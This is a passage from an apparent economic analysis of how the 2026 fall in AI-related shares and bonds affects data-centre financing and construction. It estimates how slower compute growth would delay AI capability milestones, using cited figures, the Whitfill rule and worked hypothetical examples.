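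Share prices also suggest that data centres are exposed to the wider market. Van Nieuwerburgh measured how closely the shares of listed American data-centre landlords followed the S&P 500 index over successive 36-month periods up to December 2025. In the earlier periods, a 10% fall in the index typically went with a fall of about 5% in the landlords' shares. In recent years, the shares have typically fallen by about as much as the index. Contracts may not have caused this change, since investors may have begun to treat the landlords as technology stocks.

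### How one smaller order could stop other projects

Schmedders argues that a large customer could set off a credit crisis just by scaling back its plans, even if it didn't default. The hypothetical example below traces one such shock.

1. A hyperscaler had planned to rent ten new data centres but decides it needs only seven. It continues to pay for all the ones it already uses.
2. Investors begin to doubt other projects with the same tenant and want a higher return. If the yield on a 20-year bond that pays 6.58% rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 10%. Holders of $27 billion of these bonds lose $2.7 billion on paper, although nobody has missed a payment.
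3. Funds that own the bonds face withdrawals from worried clients. They raise cash by selling other AI debt, including loans to companies that have never dealt with the hyperscaler.
4. A neocloud has to replace a $4 billion loan. It earns $500 million a year after running costs, enough to pay $360 million of interest at 9%. Lenders now want 14%, or $560 million. The company can't pay that and goes bankrupt with its data centres full.
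5. Lenders to new projects want the owners to contribute more. When debt could cover 90% of the cost, $3 billion of the owners' money was enough for a $30 billion campus. If debt can cover only 70%, the same $3 billion pays for a $10 billion campus.
6. Chip orders fall, and suppliers have less money to invest in their customers or guarantee their debts. AI developers find it harder to raise money and rent less compute, so the hyperscaler cuts its plans again.

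The hyperscaler's first decision removed three data centres. The change in lending terms could remove many more because, although lenders are still lending, owners of new projects can build only a third as much with the same money. The compute stock would fall below plan a year or more later.

Some of these steps have already happened on a smaller scale. In July the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on large AI investments made with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, forcing it to sell, according to an IMF example in Realtid's *IMF*. The bond manager Pimco had put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into an Oracle data centre. It had sold about half of both by late October, Schmedders writes, before AI bond prices fell further. Pimco sold at a profit, so this was not a forced sale, but the next large project may have to find another buyer.

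The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, described a similar chain in a speech on 16 November. Investment funds now own more AI shares and bonds, and he warned that a sudden fall in prices could lead to large withdrawals and forced sales, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. The ECB's review two days later added that growing debt makes it easier for losses to spread from shares to bonds, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. The IMF has also become more worried. In October 2025 its then chief economist thought a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because companies were paying for the boom mainly with equity.

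### How far hyperscalers' cash could limit the damage

Arun became less worried about a sudden collapse. In 2025 he feared that many borrowers would have to refinance in the same few years, just when they needed new chips. By the summer of 2026 he thought that bonds like Hyperion's had delayed this danger, because they last as long as the leases and don't need refinancing before then.

He also describes a planned data centre where a single long-term loan will cover construction and operation. The hyperscaler has agreed to pay for any construction overruns and to start paying rent even if the site has no power yet. A deal like this would break the chain at step 4, because the owner never has to go back to lenders in a bad year.

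Arun now expects a slower and more concentrated correction. Hyperscalers could keep building while smaller firms failed, and might end up controlling the market because nobody else could get enough money and electricity. He rejects the comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, partly because people's homes are not at stake and the market for repackaged data-centre loans is still small.

Official tests also suggest the financial system could survive an AI bust. The IMF estimates that a correction would leave global output 0.4% lower by 2028 and investment 1.3% lower, and its stress test found that banks would remain broadly resilient, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reported that euro area banks had committed only €24.3 billion to 165 large companies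 in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries by June. In May the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and found limited direct losses at euro area institutions but larger indirect ones, particularly at insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

These tests are only indirectly relevant to AI timelines, because banks could survive a bust that stopped most new data centres. The world invests very roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 1.3% fall would be about $400 billion. If the whole fall were in AI investment, it would equal more than half of what the four biggest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Other industries would presumably account for some of it, but a loss that is small for the world economy could still be very large for AI.

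The hyperscalers also have limited cash, since their capex already exceeds their operating cash flow. The $4.5 trillion of commitments equals about six years of the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. This comparison overstates the burden, because the ECB's eight companies include Nvidia and Broadcom, which also earn a lot of cash, and because many of the payments are for equipment and services that will bring in revenue.

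A hyperscaler that wanted to save cash could cancel plans much more easily than break contracts, so its existing landlords and their lenders would probably still get paid. A developer with land and a grid connection but no signed lease would have no claim on the hyperscaler's cash, and might have to wait until the hyperscaler wanted another campus.

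## What the 2026 fall in AI bonds and shares has done to building so far

The fall in AI shares and bonds since June 2026 is a partial test of whether investors' losses slow construction. It has hurt weak borrowers badly, but by early December it had probably delayed few data centres, because most of the well-known projects that slipped were waiting for electricity or permits. The data centres opening now mostly got their funding in 2025 or earlier, however, so the full effect on construction would not show yet.

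### How far shares fell

Companies linked to data centres, including manufacturers, utilities and mining firms, lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). They had gained $9.4 trillion over the previous 12 months, so they were still worth about $5.2 trillion more than in mid-2025.

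The wider American market began to fall later. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October and had lost about $8 trillion, or more than 11%, by 20 November (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026). Shares in weak borrowers fell furthest. By early November CoreWeave's shares were 63% below their high for the year and Oracle's were 55% below, compared with 22% for Meta (Protos, *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash*, 2026).

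Some of these losses had little to do with whether AI spending will pay off. Nvidia lost $448 billion of market value on 5 November alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connected that day's falls with the midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. When the company reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose 33% in a day and the S&P 500 regained about $3 trillion. Share prices reacted so strongly to whether one executive kept his job that they are a poor guide to how much money is available for data centres.

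Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Alphabet's shares fell from 28 times earnings to 15 within a year, according to the strategist Charlie Bilello's figures in HeadTopics' *AI Investment Correction Hits Nvidia, Meta, and Alphabet Amid Valuation Reset*. Investors buying $10 billion of new shares would have received a claim on about $360 million of annual earnings at the old ratio, compared with about $670 million now.

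Large companies have paid that price and kept raising money. Between July and early November, AI companies announced more than $200 billion of debt and equity deals, by Protos's count. These included a $25 billion bond from Microsoft, its first major American debt sale in nine years. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). The Nasdaq fell by more than 5% the next day.

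OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, but this is weak evidence of a shortage of money. In June the company was already considering a 2027 listing, reportedly to hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), though he had an obvious reason not to blame investors.

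OpenAI's private fundraising is better evidence. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Raising $30 billion at the lower valuation would have diluted the existing owners by only about 2.4%, which they could easily have accepted, so investors evidently didn't want to buy that much. Even so, $1.25 trillion is higher than the valuation OpenAI was reportedly holding out for in June.

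### Borrowing fell by 80%, then partly recovered

AI-related borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 世界新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*. Large technology companies borrowed about $306 billion between January and August in the American investment-grade market, which serves companies with strong credit ratings, but nothing there in September.

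The freeze did not last. AI-related debt issuance for November had reached $80 billion by the 29th, the second-highest monthly total of the year, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | AI-related debt issued ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| January to May | 236 |
| June | 113 |
| July and August | about 94 |
| September | 23 |
| October | about 53 |
| November, to the 29th | 80 |

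The total for January to May comes from *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). The July, August and October amounts are running totals minus the known months. They are approximate because the November figures may come from a slightly different count.

Morgan Stanley attributed the September fall mainly to how much companies had borrowed earlier in the year. It also mentioned investors' doubts about long-term returns and growing political opposition to data centres. The recovery in November fits the main explanation, since doubts about returns had hardly gone away by then. By volume, 2026 was already a record year for AI lending, with a total of $599 billion, more than two and a half times that of 2025. The Federal Reserve, which defines AI debt differently, had counted more than $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate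 Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Prices differ far more between borrowers than the monthly totals suggest. The Reuters analysis in CNA measured how much spreads had risen over three months on 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Major cloud companies | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
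| All data-centre projects | 118 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 |

Black Pearl and Helios both borrow to build data centres for a tenant, so the gap between them probably depends largely on what lenders think of the tenants, Amazon and CoreWeave. Lenders have become choosier but still fund this kind of project.

For a hypothetical $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of debt, an extra 118 basis points adds $83 million a year to the interest. If the owners hope for a 12% return on the full cost, or $1.2 billion a year, the extra interest takes 7% of that return. This would stop a marginal project but few good ones. An extra 557 basis points adds $390 million a year, about a third of the hoped-for return, which few projects could absorb.

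CoreWeave plans to avoid new unsecured debt through 2027 while its bonds yield around 17.5%, and it expects its next chip-backed loan to cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. In October, investors put the chance that CoreWeave would default at more than 60%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, called the market irrational and said signed contracts would more than cover the company's debts, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble* (2026) reported.

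Borrowing costs have risen more than spreads have, because the safe interest rate has also risen. The yield on 10-year US government bonds passed 5.30% in October, its highest level since 2002, according to Khaleej Times' *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026). Even Meta had to offer more than 7% to borrow. War and energy prices have pushed up inflation, which explains some of the rise in yields, though some analysts think borrowing by AI companies also contributes. Spreads barely moved for the strongest hyperscalers, so their higher borrowing costs mostly reflect the safe rate rather than lenders' views of AI.

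### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover financing costs, announced capital spending and a 12% return. It expects them to earn no more than $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026).

Part of this gap is profit, and owners can earn less than 12% and still repay their lenders, so the gap is not a forecast of unpaid debts. Some of it also arises because the count stops in 2030, although a data centre that opens in 2029 will keep earning after that. Gartner thinks the earliest owners could reach the 12% return is the end of 2032.

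The estimate also assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace and spend another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030. If revenue falls short, they can close much of the gap by building less. That would delay milestones even if no large company went bankrupt.

Gartner is most pessimistic about neoclouds. It expects customers to spend $66 billion renting AI computing in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030, too little for most providers to recover their investment before their chips need replacing. CoreWeave alone plans $35 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026).

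Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. That would include companies that merge or sell themselves to a competitor, so the forecast is mainly about changes of ownership, and Gartner does not predict that 80% of the machines will stop.

### Why projects stopped or slipped

The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or rejected in 2026. Michael Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, took the figure from the Financial Times. The count also covers the months before the sell-off, and it does not separate short delays from cancellations. It may also exaggerate the loss of compute, because developers announce many projects they never build. The brokerage Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned American capacity credible.

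Individual cases reveal more about causes.

| Project | What happened | Main reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Project Lighthouse, Wisconsin | Opening likely to slip from 2028 to 2029 or later | Slow approval of grid construction |
| Oracle's campus in New Mexico | Work has begun, but the site lacks enough power | Power permits |
| Edged Compute's data centre, Chicago | Opening moved into 2028 | Power transmission |
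| Nscale's first UK data centre | Microsoft reportedly withdrew as main tenant | No grid power expected until the 2030s |
| SoftBank's gas turbines | Nearly 30% of equipment orders cancelled | More ordered than needed |
| OnePWR's generators | Anthropic took over the order | OnePWR lacked the money |

Electricity or permits held up all four data centres in the table. In Oracle's two cases, the lenders' losses came after the delay. Loans tied to the Wisconsin project have traded at around 90 cents on the dollar, and some of the $18 billion of New Mexico debt at around 80. According to 世界新聞網, Oracle has also issued a force majeure notice in New Mexico, claiming that events outside its control have affected its obligations.

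If a building opens a year late, an owner who has borrowed $7 billion at 9% pays $630 million of interest that year without collecting rent. Late buildings and low debt prices will therefore often appear together, even when money was plentiful at the start. Anyone who counts distressed loans as evidence that a shortage of money delays construction will overestimate the effect. The Wisconsin debt could still cause trouble later, because it comes due in 2030, perhaps only a year after the site opens.

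Local opposition affects building mainly through permits. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce moratoriums or other restrictions in 2026, according to Financial Times research that Parekh cites. Opposition can also frighten investors, as it did on 5 November, so local politics caused part of what looks like a financial problem.

On 6 November Elon Musk claimed that SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, was defaulting on turbine orders. SoftBank denied it. Four days later the company reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on power equipment and attributed it to a change in its procurement plans, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). It cancelled nearly 30% of its equipment orders, according to *软银季度巨亏1.115万亿日元* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tom's Hardware's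 *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* gave the impression that SoftBank had given up all 13 gigawatts of its turbines, but that figure is the amount it had reserved.

SoftBank had reserved almost 50% more turbine capacity than it needed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*. That implies a need for about 9 gigawatts. If SoftBank cancelled 30% of the reserved capacity, it still has about that much left, so the cancellation may not delay any data centre. Developers overbook because manufacturers' waiting lists run into the early 2030s. Other companies could use the places SoftBank gave up.

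Borrowing costs may still have influenced the decision. SoftBank borrowed $11 billion in late September at nearly 10% interest, and the cost of insuring its debt against default has risen by about half since January. A company with cheaper credit might have kept its surplus turbines while it tried to sell them.

OnePWR, a Texas equipment supplier, is the clearest case of a company that ran out of money. It couldn't pay for generators it had ordered from Caterpillar two years earlier. Anthropic took over the order in September for $3.4 billion, according to Financial Times reporting in 虎嗅网's *AI算力电力缺口推动科技大厂直接采购发电设备* (2026). It got 1.7 gigawatts of equipment, for delivery over the next two years, at prices from before the recent increases.

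A lack of chips, as well as a lack of money, can delay a model. Chinese technology shares lost $1.7 trillion after the end of June, but Tencent blamed a chip shortage when it warned that its next model might be late, according to Yu and Hsu in *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout*. The new American export rules would make that shortage worse.

A developer that paused training for safety reasons would also reach its next milestone late, though other customers could still use its data centres. Forecasters should therefore check why a milestone was late before attributing the delay to the sell-off.

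### Budgets, chip orders and new capacity

The best evidence of a general slowdown would be lower budgets for 2027. But in October analysts expected hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting in UNN's *The AI boom is reshaping the global debt market* (2026). If that forecast covers the same four companies as the $720 billion to $740 billion planned for 2026, spending would rise by more than a third.

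That forecast is a weak substitute for the companies' own guidance, and it was made before their third-quarter results and the worst falls in share prices. It also assumes that lenders will provide the money. Khaleej Times reports that Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than twice what they borrowed in the first nine months of 2026.

Chip sales were still growing in the autumn. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. But customers order chips months before delivery, so much of that revenue comes from decisions they made before October.

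Nvidia is also helping to finance its customers. It has preliminary agreements with six investment firms, which aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, and it may guarantee up to $125 billion of this, Asianet Newsable reports. Orders could therefore hold up for a while after ordinary lenders withdrew, but Nvidia would take on growing risk.

The companies with the most left to build are among the most exposed to the fall. The neocloud Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned to have nearly 500,000. Another neocloud, Nebius, has raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to its chief executive. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy has yet to complete a data centre and needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised, mostly to OpenAI. It has put its stock market listing on hold.

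If these companies can't raise the money, most of the capacity they have promised will be late or will need another builder. Their customers may find one. Anthropic, for example, can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia is delayed, and could then spend the money elsewhere. But a replacement builder that needed a new site would have to wait for power and permits again.

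### Delay or transfer?

So far there is little evidence for either effect of a financing bust. Project Lighthouse has probably slipped by a year or more, but mainly because of the grid. Most of the data centres that lost their funding in autumn 2026 would have opened in 2028.

The OnePWR deal shows that an order can go ahead even if its first buyer runs out of money. But it is a poor parallel to the sale of Global Crossing, because Anthropic bought undelivered generators at the original prices, when many other companies wanted such equipment. CoreWeave, the most prominent distressed borrower, was still operating its 51 data centres in October.

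A shortage of new data centres also makes existing ones less likely to sell cheaply. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson told the New York Times that slower financing makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable, according to The Business Times. If money and power both limit construction while customers still want more compute, there will be no glut like the one in fibre, and a failed neocloud's data centres might sell for close to what they cost. Machines would pass cheaply to new owners only if demand fell as well.

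Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031, when many of the sites now under construction will need tenants. His forecast is an opinion, but the timing is plausible because data centres that lenders have already financed will keep opening until then.

### Signs of a general bust

The sell-off would become a general bust if companies with good credit and finished plans could no longer raise money. Two deals that banks were preparing in the autumn are useful tests because both need many investors. SpaceX wanted to borrow $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, and Broadcom and Anthropic were seeking about $60 billion. If lenders refused even with chips as security, or offered only a fraction of the amount, the trouble would have spread well beyond unsecured neocloud bonds.

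Another month like September would be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily in spring may not need to borrow much in autumn. A whole quarter without investment-grade AI bonds would be much harder to explain that way, especially if companies had tried to sell them and failed.

Budget cuts also need careful interpretation. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending because suppliers were late, not because it was short of money. Cuts by several hyperscalers at once, while power and chips were available, would more likely point to a shortage of money, as would a fall in Nvidia's revenue while it still had chips to sell.

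CoreWeave's bankruptcy alone would not show that a lack of financing was stopping construction, since its data centres could keep running under a new owner. The company has about $15 billion of debt due through 2028, and it matters whether lenders would refinance such a company while its customers are still paying. The clearest sign would be a project that had a grid connection, permits and a creditworthy tenant but stopped because nobody would lend to it. Several such projects in different states would rule out most other explanations.

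## Calculating the delay from slower growth in computing power

New computing capacity would keep arriving for a year or more after AI companies cut their spending. To estimate the delay to a milestone, we therefore first need to work out when the shortage of computing power would begin, and then how much it would slow progress.

### How long capacity keeps arriving

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead times for the different ways of getting more compute.

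| Way of adding compute | Typical investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

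These figures suggest that a bust would reduce compute in stages. If lenders withdrew at the start of 2027, companies with room in their data centres would be short of chips by mid-2027. The data centres that went unbuilt would be ones that would have opened in 2028 or 2029. If chipmakers also cancelled new factories, chips could be scarce in 2031 or 2032, perhaps after investors had returned.

Recovery takes just as long, so a company that could borrow again in 2029 might wait until 2031 for its next large data centre. The lag therefore postpones the shortage without shortening it, and only the milestones that developers reach before the shortage starts avoid a delay.

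Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, discussed this lag with a reader of his post on a possible crash in AI shares. The reader argued that a crash would slow AI more than it would slow iPhone development, because AI progress depends on investment that keeps growing, whereas Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. A cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then further advances in AI might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that lower investment and weaker AI were less likely to reinforce each other.

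Todd's argument is strongest for a short bust. If spending stayed low for four years, the two years of capacity already on the way would cover only half. He also noted that, since he wrote the post, AI companies had become more dependent on debt and hyperscalers' capex had grown relative to their revenue. Capacity can be counted on only if somebody has already raised the money to finish it, as with Hyperion.

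Epoch AI expects lead times to slow the growth of compute even without a bust. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in the size of a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they fund a smaller step and wait to see what its products earn. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. A single longer wait at the end would account for only about two of those five years. The rest comes from waits adding up over successive rounds of investment.

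Epoch AI is not certain how large this effect is. The added lead time per tenfold increase might be only four months, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Developers could also protect their largest training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of their compute. Even so, a scenario that extends the 2.2x trend to 2030 may already be too optimistic, and it would be wrong to blame a bust for all of any later delay.

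### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule for how slower growth in compute affects time horizons. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, while developers' R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model connects the two trends with two equations. The first is

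Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train the model. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find methods that need half as much compute for the same result. The function F converts the product A × C, called effective compute, into a time horizon. The second equation describes how methods improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

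Deriving the rule takes three steps. All the growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 3x a year is about 1.7x a year. At that rate, tripling takes two years instead of one.

1. The growth rate of the time horizon equals γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If methods improve faster than that, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows them down. If they improve more slowly, the growing number of experiments speeds them up.
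3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow at its rate, g. Substituting this into the first step gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and R&D compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant over that period. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon and lengthen its doubling time from seven months to 14.

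Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments makes it nearly eight times as long, because the extra experiments lead to better methods.

The second equation includes no researchers, human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues chose this simplification because compute may be the main limit on research. The simplification also assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software on a fixed amount of compute, and they say the model would become inaccurate if AI began to do so.

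Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ stays constant as compute grows. They needed models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so they chose the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than usual, and estimated the others from scores on standard tests. Then they checked whether the horizon rose with compute at the same slope in every group of results.

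The shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute. Correcting for the larger Llama models having trained on no more text than the smaller ones raised this to 95%. However, the largest models gained slightly less than the straight line predicted, and the test covered only two families. It also held methods fixed, so it could not show whether compute for experiments is what improves them. That untested link accounts for nearly half of the effect of compute in the model.

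### A planned slowdown at OpenAI

To forecast delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. On this path, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

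A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon would be delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because developers reach them later, so more of the work falls in the years of slow growth. If the slight levelling-off among the largest models is real, delays would be longer. A curve that allows for it delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two under the straight-line rule.

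These forecasts are for a slowdown that OpenAI was planning, not for a bust. A bust could begin earlier and end sooner, and might affect some developers much more than others.

The starting trend also predates the 2026 data. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, already discussed a more recent doubling time of about four months. On a faster trend, a bust could delay fewer milestones because more would be reached before it took effect. Five doublings take 35 months on the old seven-month trend but 20 months on the faster one, so a shortage that began after two years would delay a milestone five doublings away only on the old trend.

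Faster growth in time horizons is also a problem for the rule, because the ratio between the two growth rates has changed unless growth in R&D compute sped up by a similar amount. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects the speed-up is temporary. Developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. If he is right, the old ratio may return.

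### Three examples of a bust

The examples below apply the rule to imaginary busts, and none comes from a published forecast. They assume that compute normally grows 3x a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a slightly higher rate, 3.3x, for the world's total stock of AI chips.

**A temporary slowdown.** Suppose the growth rate of R&D compute falls from g₁ to g₂ for T years and then recovers. During those T years, the developer makes as much progress as it would normally make in T × g₂/g₁ years. The delay is the difference:

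delay = T × (1 − g₂/g₁)

Two years at a quarter of the old growth rate would therefore put computing power 1.5 years behind schedule. Any milestone that was due more than six months after the slowdown began would slip by the full 1.5 years, whether it was due in 2030 or 2040.

If computing power grows at a quarter of its old rate, developers buy much less of it. A developer that has 100 units of compute and triples its stock every year would plan to add 200 units in the next year. At a quarter of that growth rate it would add only 32, which is 84% below plan and about half of the 67 units it added the year before.

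But even steady purchases can cause a long delay. If the same developer kept adding 67 units every year, it would need three years to reach the 300 units it had planned to have after one. A milestone that required those 300 units would be two years late. This estimate ignores old chips wearing out and new chips doing more for the same price, which would partly offset each other.

If the developer's compute shrank, the delay would be longer than the bust. A developer that lost half its compute over two years would be about 2.6 years behind schedule, because after the two-year bust it would need another 0.6 years of normal growth to get back to where it started.

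Suppose growth in computing power halves permanently at the beginning of 2027. All the remaining progress then takes twice as long. A milestone due in 2029, two years away, would take four years and move to 2031. One due in 2033, six years away, would take twelve years and move to 2039.

The lag in construction would shorten the delay. If compute already paid for kept growth at its old rate until 2029, the first milestone would arrive on time and the second in 2037. Distant milestones would still be far more sensitive to a permanent slowdown than to a temporary one. The most important thing to predict is therefore whether growth returns to its old rate after a bust. A recovery in spending to its old level would not be enough to restore that rate.

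Even if the world's stock of AI compute stops growing, one lab can still gain compute by taking over the machines of failed companies. If its share rises from 15% to 45%, its compute triples, which is as much as it would normally grow in one year. After a two-year freeze, the lab would be one year behind schedule instead of two.

The laboratory can triple its share of the world's compute only once, because tripling it again would require 135% of the total. Even the first tripling would be extraordinary, because the laboratory would need about as much compute as all the leading developers combined probably use now.

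Some scenarios already include a transfer of this kind. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold by December 2027, because the world's stock grows about tenfold and the company's share of it grows fourfold. If a bust stopped the world's stock from growing, the company could still get its fourfold increase by buying machines cheaply, but that would deliver only two of the 5.3 doublings already in the forecast.

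### Researchers and better methods

The rule probably overstates the delay if researchers can make progress without much more compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by adding human researchers to their second equation, using an estimate that researchers contribute about two-thirds of the input to finding better methods and compute contributes one-third. If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% under the rule.

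Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of faster staff growth, at two to three times a year in leading laboratories. But hiring costs money too, and a developer that could not pay for chips might well stop recruiting. If staff growth slowed as much as compute growth, the simple rule would apply again.

Better methods could matter more than extra staff. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that improved methods cut the compute needed for the same work by a factor of 3.5 each year, although their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 37. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of tenfold a year. If methods kept improving this fast regardless of what happened to compute, a bust would cause a much smaller delay. The table shows this smaller delay for the temporary slowdown above, two years at a quarter of the usual growth in compute.

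| Assumption | Eventual delay |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute determines all progress | 1.5 years |
| Research staff keep growing 1.6x a year | 1.2 years |
| Research staff keep growing 2.5x a year | 1.1 years |
| Methods keep improving 3.5x a year, whatever happens to compute | 0.7 years |
| Methods keep improving 10x a year, whatever happens to compute | 0.5 years |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic for a long bust. Past research suggests that new methods have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case:

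capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 3 and A is 5, capability is 9. Raising A to 50 leaves capability at 9, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. If T then doubles to 6, capability rises to 36. If AI progress worked this way, researchers could keep making discoveries throughout a bust, but those discoveries wouldn't raise capability until developers could afford more compute.

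Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they expected a fixed amount, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. No frontier developer has yet had to work for years without more compute, so it is hard to know how well this would work.

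Even if progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, it would not slow down at once. The Whitfill rule describes the long run. The adjustment takes only months while compute grows quickly, but it would take longer in a bust. If β is 0.5, a developer would make about one year's worth of normal progress during the two-year slowdown, compared with half a year's worth under the rule, and would end the slowdown about one year behind. The delay would then grow towards 1.5 years, because the missed experiments would leave the developer with weaker methods than planned. A forecast based only on the first milestone after a bust could therefore underestimate the delay to later ones.

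### Moving compute between customers and research

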